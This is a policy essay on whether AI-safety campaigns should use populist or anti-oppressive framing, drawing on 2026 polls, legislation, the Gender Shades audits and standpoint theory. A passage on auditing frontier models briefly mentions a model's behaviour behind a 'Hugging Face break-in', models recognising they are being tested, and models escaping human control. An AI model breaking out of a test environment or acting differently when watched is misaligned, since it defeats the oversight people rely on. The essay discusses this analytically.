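Savage Minds' *AI Populism is Coming* defines populism as naming a divide between ordinary people and an out-of-touch elite and proposing in plain language to do something about it. An anti-oppressive appeal also draws distinctions among ordinary people, because some are worse off than others and some benefit from the disadvantage of others. Savage Minds complains that progressives use populist language to disguise their own ideology, and that voters notice at once.

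Two leaflets about the same hiring software could ask for the same law in different terms. One says that a billionaire's program threw your application away unread, and the other says that the program discriminates against Black women. A white man with sixty rejections may well think the first leaflet is about him and read the second as a claim that somebody else should get help before he does. A Black woman with as many rejections might find that the first leaflet doesn't mention why she was rejected.

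In *The AI Factions*, a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, Gage (2026) treats AI Populists and AI Ethics as separate factions in American politics. The populists think the problem is who controls AI. They raise money from tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors, and spend it on elections. AI Ethics has influence but doesn't spend money on campaigns. Some organisations could belong to either faction. For example, AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* tells campaigners that AI is "a fight about power, not progress", a message that would suit both.

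The two approaches can also lead to different results. If forty prosperous towns refuse a data centre, the company will look for a town that can't afford to refuse. Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, says that cuts in state and federal funding have left local governments "desperate for revenue", as Saxena (2026) reports in *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress*. A populist could fairly claim forty victories, but someone who wanted to protect the worst-off would have to find out who lives beside the site the company eventually got. The Nation's *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers* mentions the worry that the Colossus complex, owned by Elon Musk's xAI, burdens marginalised communities.

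### Polls, an experiment and the 2026 midterms

Opposition to data centres in the United States crosses party lines. In a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026, 85% of Democrats, 76% of independents and 55% of Republicans opposed new ones in their communities, and 79% of voters considered safety more important than innovation in AI. Both results appear in Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*, an opinion piece by campaigners who want construction to stop. According to Savage Minds, an NBC poll in March 2026 found that 57% of registered voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, while 34% thought the opposite, and that voters trusted neither party to deal with the issue.

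Many voters also take the gravest dangers seriously when asked. In September, the pollster David Shor found that 64% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to threaten humanity's survival and 80% expected widespread job losses, thezvi reports in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. In The New Republic's *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta*, a candidate for Congress recalls planning to avoid the subject for months, but voters raised it at every event in the first week. Parents asked about addiction and scams, and a 73-year-old watermelon grower feared that "rogue bots" might kill everyone.

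It is harder to say how much AI matters to voters. It came only 22nd of 39 issues in Shor's ranking, roughly level with crime. In November, 56% of voters told NBC's exit poll that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. AI had become more prominent by then, but the questions also differ. People readily agree that an issue is important when a pollster brings it up, whereas a ranking measures its importance relative to other issues.

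These results measure distrust of AI and of the companies that build it, not whether voters want disabled benefit claimants or Black job applicants to have a special say over the software used to judge them.

Experiments on other policies offer some guidance. In a 2021 survey experiment, the political scientists Micah English and Joshua Kalla compared racial and class-based arguments for six progressive policies, including a higher minimum wage and student debt cancellation. Racial framing reduced support, while the class argument was generally the most successful across racial and political groups. Supporters of a "race-class narrative" had earlier reported better results for messages that mention race but accuse the powerful of using it to divide people. They were testing a message they hoped to promote, so their findings deserve more caution. None of this work concerned AI, and someone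 just rejected by a biased model might react differently from someone reading about student debt.

The experiments also fit Trippenbach and colleagues' argument that everyday subjects raise more concern about AI than catastrophe does. A campaigner seeking the largest majority would probably print the first leaflet.

The midterm elections of November 2026 offer limited evidence for that approach. Two populist groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, campaigned against ten candidates, and Gage reports that they all lost. Gage's count is 11 because both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the groups' money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave. The wave doesn't explain the defeat of the tenth, California Democrat Jimmy Gomez, but that was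 only one race.

Voters also opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. Those votes are better evidence of attitudes to data centres than of attitudes to AI. In Howell, nearly two thirds of the speakers brought up water, a problem that Understanding AI describes as greatly exaggerated. People who have stopped a data centre near their homes may take no further interest in AI companies.

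### What happened to the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

The populist approach has also produced a bill in Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in March, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June. It would forbid building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passes laws that require the government to approve AI products before their release, ensure that workers share in the gains, prevent new data centres from raising electricity bills, and let communities reject data centres that affect them.

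The AI Data Center Moratorium Act combines several kinds of worry. Its findings quote Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the risk of extinction and list the personal fortunes of five billionaires, starting with Elon Musk's $826.6 billion. Federal reviewers would have to check that a product doesn't threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity". But the text never mentions race. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders' office, quotes him attacking "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" when the sponsors announced the bill. The bill's community veto comes closest to an anti-oppressive theory of change because it gives power to the people who live with the consequences, though a rich suburb would have the same veto as a poor one.

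The bill has made little progress. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) records no action in the Senate since the bill was referred to a committee. *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reports that in July a House committee prepared to vote on energy legislation for data centres without considering a moratorium. According to a hostile commentary, *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026), the House version had 20 co-sponsors by early November, all Democrats. Unless Congress passes the bill before the new session begins on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

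The idea of a moratorium on data center construction has done better. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, announced a one-year moratorium in her state. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports that leading House Democrats called for a national one after the midterms. So did Josh Hawley, the Republican senator who is investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. In Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), the economist Matt Hasan doubts that this will be enough. He says a coalition that wants companies to be accountable is not the same as one prepared to halt construction nationwide.

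Votes on milder bills support his view. The Ratepayer Protection Act passed the House by 417 votes to 3, partly because it required so little of anyone. It would only have made state regulators consider rules to keep the costs of data centres off household electricity bills. Senate Democrats blocked it because they thought it was too weak. The Senate vote was 57 to 43, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*.

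In November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to begin debate on a bill that would make data centres pay for the power they need. The bill would also speed up approvals for energy projects (Greenwood, 2026, *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills*), so senators who voted no didn't necessarily oppose making data centres pay.

The Sanders bill contains so little anti-oppressive language that its history isn't a test of whether such language wins or loses support. It does suggest that even a popular attack on rich companies runs into difficulty when it involves calling on Congress to stop them from building.

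### Tying safety to one party

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a popular movement for AI safety would probably do more harm than good. He told Transformer that the field's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could destroy both. He also fears that campaigners would neglect extinction once they tried to address everyone's concerns. Data-centre bans and child-safety laws attract supporters, but they aren't necessarily good policy against the gravest risks.

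The numbers in Congress are another reason for caution. Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in the new Congress, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to help. If President Trump vetoed a bill, its supporters would need two thirds of both chambers:

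- 290 votes in the House, or about 31 Republicans in addition to every Democrat
- 67 votes in the Senate, or 11 Republicans in addition to every Democrat

An appeal that only Democrats like could still lead to state laws, because Democrats will govern 30 states and won full control of six more.

Some people in AI safety argue more generally that if safety becomes part of a culture war, the side that adopts it may win and regulate AI well, win and regulate it badly, or lose. They think only the first outcome helps, and that it is less likely than the other two combined.

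The Trump administration has already made some anti-oppressive vocabulary a disadvantage in federal contracting. The executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, from July 2025, requires agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It describes "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an ideology that distorts AI, and lists unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism among its concepts. Systemic racism is close to what Young meant by structural oppression. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance on applying the order to contracts. The order doesn't cover what companies sell to the public, but a developer that advertised its model as anti-oppressive would give federal buyers a reason to choose a competitor.

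Politicians with little else in common can cooperate if each has their own reason to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In September 2026 Sanders appeared at a conference with Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and both demanded strong restrictions on AI. Their agreement was limited. Sanders wanted an immediate pause and a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted to slow AI down and cut China off from American technology, according to NPR's guide to the factions, *The AI safety debate is confusing* (Texas Public Radio). *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* recommends framing AI safety so that each political tribe has "a native reason to care", and warns that "regulate tech companies" already sounds left-wing. Bannon's supporters may accept an argument for restricting AI when he makes it but reject it from an activist who also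 wants to end structural racism.

Partisan campaigns can also unseat politicians in the other party who might help restrain the industry. Tomorrow Together worked to defeat Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas, who had said he would support local moratoriums. Its other targets included Husted, who led the push for the Ratepayer Protection Act in the Senate, and Representative Tom Barrett, who had joined two Democrats on a bill against secret data-centre deals. Democrats had reasons to distrust Husted, who used to favour data centres and whose bill was optional. But a Republican considering criticism of the industry may conclude that its critics would campaign against him anyway.

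In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, a blogger who writes as garrison (2026) argues that the fear of polarisation is exaggerated, because partisan support for a popular policy makes the politician look better without making the policy look worse. When Sanders came out against Flock surveillance cameras, for example, many people on the right said they disliked him but agreed. Trump also gave way on tariffs after intense partisan criticism, because the policy was unpopular and the criticism hurt him. These are anecdotes, and garrison doesn't look for cases in which a popular cause did suffer from its supporters. Even if the argument is right, it covers the regulation of AI companies, which is popular, and not the language of oppression, which may not be.

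But avoiding that language offers only limited protection from attack. The Dossier's *The ‘Trust and Safety’ Regime Wants Its Power Back*, a right-wing attack on Guardrails Alliance, predicts that developers will have to satisfy a Democratic bureaucracy's idea of social justice. Humans First set out to win over conservatives and got Bannon to sign its founding document, but The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* still attacks it as a disguised project of the effective altruist left. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders promote much of this criticism for their own ends. If so, they would attack any movement that threatened their business, whatever words it used.

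Wording may affect who supports a policy. The Dossier's article on Guardrails Alliance accepts that protecting people from "unlawful discrimination" is an appropriate aim, though it rejects "social justice". A law requiring hiring software to obey existing anti-discrimination rules might therefore withstand an objection that would defeat a law against structural oppression, even if both laws helped the same job applicants.

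### Objections from inside the coalition

Groups that campaign on jobs, civil rights or surveillance have reason to wonder whether AI safety organisations are using them. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that warns about extinction, told Transformer that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". Someone who has spent ten years fighting wrongful arrests may resent hearing her cause described as a side road. Transformer also suggests that present problems may be "the gateway" that gets extinction onto the agenda.

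In *the flood*, Leicht describes a dispute over a draft federal law that makes this suspicion more concrete. The draft offered what he considers real gains in safety, but in exchange it would have overridden many state laws on AI development. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a leading safety group, ran advertisements against Representative Lori Trahan over the draft. According to Leicht, the advertisements did not mention its merits for safety and focused on alleged links between overriding state laws and civil rights violations, murders and school shootings.

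The safety group turned down a deal that a group concerned only with extinction would have had good reason to take, and it did so to defend state laws that its partners may depend on. Although the group seems to be borrowing other people's causes for an advertisement, a coalition partner can learn more from choices like this one, because they show what a safety group will give up.

Safety campaigners have the opposite complaint. In February 2026, Pause AI and a left-leaning group, Pull the Plug, held a joint protest in Britain. Understanding AI reports that Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears AI could cause human extinction, attended and thought most of the speeches were a generic attack on big technology companies. He was willing to work with people he disagreed with, but didn't feel that they were cooperating with him. The two sides have also backed rival candidates. In a North Carolina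 primary, a political fund led by a prominent safety advocate supported Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly beat a challenger endorsed by Sanders.

Other people on the left object that warnings about extinction, which they call "criti-hype", advertise the industry's products by implying that they are very powerful. Boyan Milanov of AI Now has argued that "doomerism" is good for big business and that companies ask for regulation so that they can set their own standards, according to AI Now Institute's *Related Press*. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that companies could be talking about slowing down because of their heavy spending rather than safety.

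The blogger thezvi replies that companies that wanted to spread these warnings wouldn't discourage their staff from talking about them, and that the most worried employees wouldn't have to resign to speak. This is a good answer for employees but a weaker one for chief executives, who can speak whenever it suits them. A coalition partner can also reasonably ask what interests a safety group's donors have, since Anthropic gave $40 million to one side of the political fight over AI safety and OpenAI's president helped fund the other.

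Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), a socialist reply, accepts that companies exaggerate but argues that the dangers are real. It looks to organised labour and state regulation to confront them together. themayadecline takes much the same position in a post, distrusting Anthropic's motives but fearing what the company is building. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have gone further and introduced a bill that AI companies would be unlikely to want as advertising. It would ban superintelligence permanently, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some of those who recklessly break the ban.

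## Do anti-oppressive methods work, and who speaks for the oppressed?

A method can be unpopular with voters and still work. Few anti-oppressive projects in AI have run long enough to show results, but one has an unusually clear record. In 2018 two researchers reported failures of commercial face-analysis software on darker-skinned women, and one of them and a colleague later checked whether the companies had fixed the problem.

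### From an audit to corrected software

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three programs that label a photographed face as male or female: Microsoft's, IBM's and Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii. Joy Buolamwini, a Black computer scientist then at MIT, has said she took up the subject after face-detection software failed to find her face until she put on a white mask.

The usual test photographs could easily hide such failures. In two standard sets that Buolamwini and Gebru examined, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin. They built a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three Nordic countries, and a dermatologist settled each person's skin type. Official portraits are an easy test because the sitters cooperate and face the camera.

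Microsoft's program was right 93.7% of the time overall. It made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men but misclassified 20.8% of darker-skinned women, who were about a fifth of the sample but accounted for roughly 56 of the program's 80 errors. Face++ misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women and IBM 34.7%. Poorer photographs from some African parliaments might have explained the higher error rates, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were sharp and consistent. All of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women.

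The three companies received the results in December 2017, before publication, and all released new versions within seven months. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the difference in error rate, in percentage points, between the groups each program handled worst and best.

| Company | May 2017 | August 2018 |
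|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 |

Naming companies in public seems to have worked. The evidence isn't conclusive, because nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored in 2017, and they may also have been improving without being named. But the named companies did show that they could correct the problem quickly once they cared about it. IBM also exaggerated its accuracy. It claimed an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini found 16.97% in their re-audit. IBM had counted only the answers in which its program was at least 99% confident.

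The corrections may have been narrow. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested software on photographs of 80 celebrities. When labelling gender, Microsoft's and Amazon's programs now differed in accuracy between groups by at most half a percentage point, while the program from Clarifai, which no one had publicly audited, differed by 19 points. But when Microsoft's and Amazon's programs estimated age, the gaps were about 29 points. The researchers suggest that companies may fix only the tasks on which auditors embarrass them. That is plausible, but the gaps may also be larger because age is harder to judge than gender. Amazon's program estimated age to within eight years only 58% of the time.

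Raji and colleagues also doubt that every task is worth fixing. Software that sorts faces into male and female can harm transgender people even when it is accurate by its own standard. Efforts to correct bias can also create new grievances. IBM, for example, assembled a more diverse set of faces from photographs on Flickr, whose users had never agreed to appear in a face-recognition dataset.

### What remains of the limits on police use

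In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM left the face-recognition market and Microsoft said it wouldn't sell to police until a federal law regulated the technology. Amazon, in *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, said it hoped Congress would use the year to write rules. Campaigners had cited the audit in a letter to Amazon, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, had cited it in letters to federal agencies. The audit probably made the companies' decisions more likely, but their timing owes much more to the protests.

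Amazon later extended its moratorium "until further notice", according to Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). MIT Technology Review (2021) pointed out that the moratorium had never applied to federal officers, such as those of the immigration enforcement agency ICE.

A lawsuit raises doubts about how much the moratorium restrained local police. Biometric Update's *Amazon Rekognition faces scrutiny in false arrest lawsuit* describes the case of Christopher Gatlin, who spent about 17 months in jail in the St. Louis area. Police had run a blurred image of a masked attacker through a face-recognition system, which returned Gatlin as a possible match. Gatlin alleges that the system used Amazon's software. The attack took place in December 2020, six months into the moratorium. Amazon says its terms forbid police to use face comparison in criminal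 investigations but allow other uses, and that it doesn't know what the St. Louis police did. If Amazon can't monitor how police use its software, it has to rely on them to follow the ban.

Congress never wrote the rules that Amazon said it was waiting for. *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026) reports that members were still trying in September 2026, with a bill that would require explicit authorisation from Congress for federal biometric systems.

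There is more evidence of change in Detroit, where police made 136 face-recognition searches in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. Three Black people whom police had arrested after false matches sued the city, and a 2024 settlement forced the department to tighten its rules. All nine searches in 2025 were still for Black men, and only one produced a lead.

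The audit is good evidence that institutions overlook harms they don't measure, and that someone subject to those harms may be the first to look for them. It is much weaker evidence for the step in the anti-oppressive causal chain where affected groups gain power. Two well-placed researchers published a table of errors, and the companies decided how to respond. Darker-skinned women got no say over any of these programs. The Detroit example supports that step better, because people who had suffered the harm used the courts to impose limits on the police. But their power came from ordinary civil rights law, which does not require anyone to dismantle a social structure.

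### Whether such an audit could work on frontier models

Gender Shades tested software that anyone could buy access to, used portraits with agreed labels, and compared rival companies. A test that gives a chatbot identical CVs under different names has the same advantages, so the method should transfer well to discrimination by frontier models.

This kind of outside audit is poorly suited to loss of control. An outsider testing OpenAI's public products would probably have missed the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, because it occurred in a test that OpenAI ran without the products' usual safeguards. A highly capable model might also realise that it is being tested, which a program that labels faces can't do. And the companies had seven months to repair their face software after learning of its faults, which might be far too long if an audit found that a released model could escape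 human control.

Publicity might still make companies compete over safety scores. But if companies fix only what auditors publicise, the auditors have to anticipate the right danger. People who have been wrongly arrested can tell auditors where to look for false matches, but nobody has comparable experience of a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

### Designing with nine practitioners

Gender Shades tested software that companies had already built. In *AI for Abolition?*, Wang, Epps and colleagues (2025) try to involve affected communities earlier. "Abolition" here means replacing prisons with other ways of keeping people safe. The project works with practitioners of restorative and transformative justice. Restorative justice brings together people who have done harm and people who have suffered it, and transformative justice also addresses the conditions that led to the harm.

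The researchers interviewed nine practitioners across the United States, seven of them people of colour, with nearly 100 years of experience between them. Six then joined a "dreaming session". They checked the researchers' interpretation of the interviews, heard a short introduction to AI, and imagined in small groups how technology might help them mediate a conflict. The team used the interviews and the session to develop six principles and twelve questions for judging a language model's answers. One question is whether an answer avoids words such as "punishment" and "should". Another is whether it recognises when courts or university offices would make the harm worse.

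The practitioners wanted more mundane things than the word "abolition" suggests: help with agendas, emails and educational material, and statistics to satisfy funders. They chose no uses in which the software would deal directly with the people in conflict.

These requests are useful, and a team that hadn't consulted practitioners might have built an automated mediator that nobody wanted. But when the study appeared, the researchers were still collecting material for test prompts and had not yet compared any models, so the study can't show that participation produces a better tool. It also illustrates how hard it is to decide whom to consult. The practitioners wanted software to record sessions and analyse people's tone. Someone who has just described an assault to a circle of near-strangers may not want to be recorded, and the researchers consulted such people only if they were also practitioners.

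### Training Black researchers

Black in AI Safety and Ethics (BASE), where Silva was a fellow, trains Black researchers for the field. According to its stated theory of change, AI safety researchers ask too narrow a set of questions when Black scholars are absent, and the exclusion of these scholars gradually disempowers Black people. BASE therefore offers teaching, mentors and contacts, and expects its graduates to influence research and governance over time. It also argues that safety teams with similar backgrounds are likely to make the same mistakes about which dangers matter.

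This is a plan to widen entry into a profession. It doesn't give control over any system to people harmed by AI, and BASE doesn't describe itself as anti-oppressive. BASE aims its funding pitch at people who worry about extinction. It says its recruits might otherwise speed up AI in industry, and promises to raise money for ethics work separately.

BASE planned twelve weeks of training and research for 20 to 40 fellows. It aimed for at least 80% of fellows to finish, 70% to complete a project and publish something, and 60% to go on to a job, internship or further fellowship. According to its later appeal, *Creating a Stronger Pipeline into Technical AI Safety Research*, BASE asked for $350,950 but raised only about $15,000 in a year. The first cohort still ran from April to July 2026, and BASE's technical director trained twenty of its fellows.

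BASE has not published completion or placement rates for the cohort, so outsiders cannot tell whether it met those targets. Silva's count of safety papers, whatever its weaknesses, is one piece of evidence for BASE's theory, on a question that few safety researchers had asked. A fairer test would compare the fellows' later work with that of applicants who narrowly missed a place. This should soon be possible, because BASE received more than 400 expressions of interest before applications opened.

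### Does anti-bias training reduce abuses of power?

Many organisations try to change the people who hold power by sending them on courses. Advocates of anti-oppression training say it helps prevent abuses of power, and sceptics have reasonably asked for evidence. There appears to be no large trial of training under that name, but psychologists have studied two closely related kinds, diversity and anti-bias training, for decades.

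Katerina Bezrukova and colleagues combined 260 samples in a 2016 meta-analysis of diversity training and found an average effect of 0.38 standard deviations, so a typical trained person scored better than about 65% of untrained people. Trainees tended to retain what they had learnt, but changes in their attitudes tended to fade.

Attempts to reduce unconscious bias have done worse. In 2016 Calvin Lai and colleagues reported tests of nine brief methods on 6,321 people. All nine worked immediately, but none still worked several hours to several days later. Patrick Forscher and colleagues pooled 492 studies in 2019 and found that changes in measured unconscious bias were usually small and didn't lead to changes in behaviour.

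Behaviour at work is also hard to change. Edward Chang and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 3,016 employees of a global company to an hour of online diversity training or to a control course. Trained employees expressed somewhat better attitudes, but there was little sign over the following weeks that the training had changed how men treated women or how white employees treated colleagues of other races.

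Studies of police training come closest to addressing the question about power, since officers can stop, arrest and hurt people. Lai and Jaclyn Lisnek (2023) studied a one-day course on bias with 3,764 American officers. A month later the officers still knew more about bias, but their concern about it had returned to its earlier level. When New York's police department introduced such training, Robert Worden and colleagues randomised the order in which units received it. They couldn't detect any effect on racial disparities in enforcement.

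More demanding training may do better. David Weisburd and colleagues (2022) gave officers in three American cities a 40-hour course in treating people fairly and listening to them. These officers made over 60% fewer arrests than a comparison group, and crime in their areas did not rise. The trial involved only 28 officers, who patrolled small areas under close attention, so it doesn't show that a whole department would get the same results.

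So the short courses that most organisations buy probably don't reduce abuses of power much. Young's account of structural oppression gives a reason to expect this, because improving people's attitudes leaves institutions unchanged. In a 2006 study of 708 American workplaces over three decades, Frank Dobbin, Alexandra Kalev and Erin Kelly found that women and Black people made larger gains in management after employers made a particular person or committee responsible for results than after they introduced training. Workplaces that appoint such committees may differ in other ways, but the finding is evidence that changing accountability works better than running workshops.

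### Knowing a system from below

Much of the case for involving oppressed people depends on standpoint theory, the view that people in subordinated positions can learn things about a social system that those above them tend to miss. Feminist philosophers such as Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding developed it from the 1980s on, drawing on Marx's account of workers. For example, a cleaner has to learn her employer's habits and moods to keep her job, but he can do his job without knowing anything about hers.

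In most careful versions of standpoint theory, a standpoint is something people have to achieve, so the theory doesn't have to claim that suffering makes people wise. For example, a rejected applicant may blame herself and begin to see a pattern only when she compares notes with others. Alison Wylie, who defended the theory in 2003, explicitly rejected the idea that oppressed people automatically know better.

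A well-known objection to standpoint theory is that it undermines itself. If everyone sees the world from a partial position, so do the oppressed, and it isn't obvious why anyone should prefer their view. Susan Hekman raised a version of this problem in 1997. She also asked how the theory could hold given the differences among women, since a rich white woman and a poor Black woman do not share a single standpoint.

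Defenders can answer that some partial views may still be better than others, depending on the question. A man arrested because of a false facial recognition match knows that the software was wrong about him, but finding out how often it is wrong about Black men in general takes a test like Gender Shades. This suggests that affected people's knowledge is most valuable for pointing out failures and proposing causes, which auditors can then measure.

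Styles, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Interrogative Reasoning and the Problem with the “Human in the Loop”*, go further and call closeness to harm "a form of expertise", citing Donna Haraway's 1988 essay on situated knowledge. But Haraway also warned there against romanticising the views of less powerful people, which she thought needed as much critical examination as anyone else's. Expertise about one harm also doesn't necessarily extend to another. A content moderator knows far more than most engineers about what her work does to people, but this gives her no special insight into whether a model is hiding its reasoning.

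### The people who get into the room

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò accepts much of standpoint theory but objects to how people apply it. In a 2020 essay, he observed that people in meetings often defer to whoever in the room belongs to the most marginalised group. But the people in the room have already had schooling, jobs and invitations that most of their group were denied. Táíwò, the son of Nigerian immigrants to the United States, included himself among those who benefit from this deference.

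He developed the argument in his book *Elite Capture* (2022). Elite capture happens when the best-placed members of a group take over a cause meant to serve the whole group, or take over the cause's resources. Economists used the term for foreign aid that ended up with prominent local people. This can happen without dishonesty. If a company wants three people to advise it on behalf of African users, it will probably find fluent English speakers with degrees who can take time off work, and they may sincerely recommend what would help people like themselves.

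Táíwò prefers what he calls constructive politics, which he judges by what it builds rather than by who spoke. One of his examples is Flint, Michigan, where officials dismissed complaints about contaminated water. The residents needed new pipes, not just a respectful hearing, and they worked with scientists to collect proof. This partly answers the worry that movements like theirs care too much about process.

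His criticism applies to AI with some force. BASE's fellows are highly skilled researchers whose lives may have little in common with those of people who label data for two dollars an hour. The practitioners in the abolition study are not the people in their circles. But elite capture does less damage to some kinds of work than to others. Buolamwini and Gebru, at MIT and Microsoft, were not typical of darker-skinned women, yet anyone can check the error rates they reported. Who holds a position matters much more when the job is to bargain or vote for other people, because those people can't easily check whether someone else would have got them a better deal.

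### Consultation without power

Even a perfectly representative group can waste its time if nobody has to listen to it. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on citizen participation for the US government, described a "ladder" of participation that runs from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She classed consultation, in the middle, as a degree of tokenism. Mona Sloane and colleagues made a similar criticism of participation in machine learning in 2020, using the term "participation-washing". Companies can present a few workshops, or even the unpaid work of users whose clicks train a model, as evidence that the public had a say.

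Styles and colleagues agree that participation is symbolic if it can't change what an institution does. They want communities to have the authority to pause a system before its harm spreads, and prefer a diverse group of overseers to one representative. Their main example is a project in Austin, Texas, in which about 409 residents took part in five meetings, and the residents' conclusions informed recommendations on the city's AI policy. By their own standard, this is closer to consultation than to shared authority, since they don't report that residents could stop anything or that the city changed any system because of them.

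Milwaukee offers a better example of what defenders mean by community control. Jannene (2026), in *Facing Pushback, MPD Halts Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, describes a meeting of the city's Fire and Police Commission where residents spoke against face recognition for more than three hours. The commissioners learnt at the meeting that the police were still asking other agencies to run searches for them. Several said they might use their authority to order the police chief to stop. The department announced a moratorium the next day.

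The residents' testimony probably mattered, but Detroit and Milwaukee also each had a body that could compel the police to change, which Austin lacked. This contrast is the strongest reply to the charge that participation is for show. It also partly answers Táíwò, because a community that controls a decision can remove representatives who serve themselves.

Community control also has limits. Milwaukee's police called their moratorium voluntary, so a later chief might end it. A 2023 state law had already taken away the commission's power to set police policy, leaving it only the power to issue directives. The opponents Jannene quotes spoke for organisations such as the American Civil Liberties Union, not as people the software had misidentified. Other residents may want the police to use the software, particularly those whose attackers are still free.

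Community control is harder to apply to a frontier model than to a city's police. Milwaukee has a boundary, a list of voters and a commission with legal authority over its police. A frontier model affects people in almost every country, and one that escaped human control could harm people who had never used it. Defenders of community control would have to decide who belongs to the community and how its members could choose representatives.
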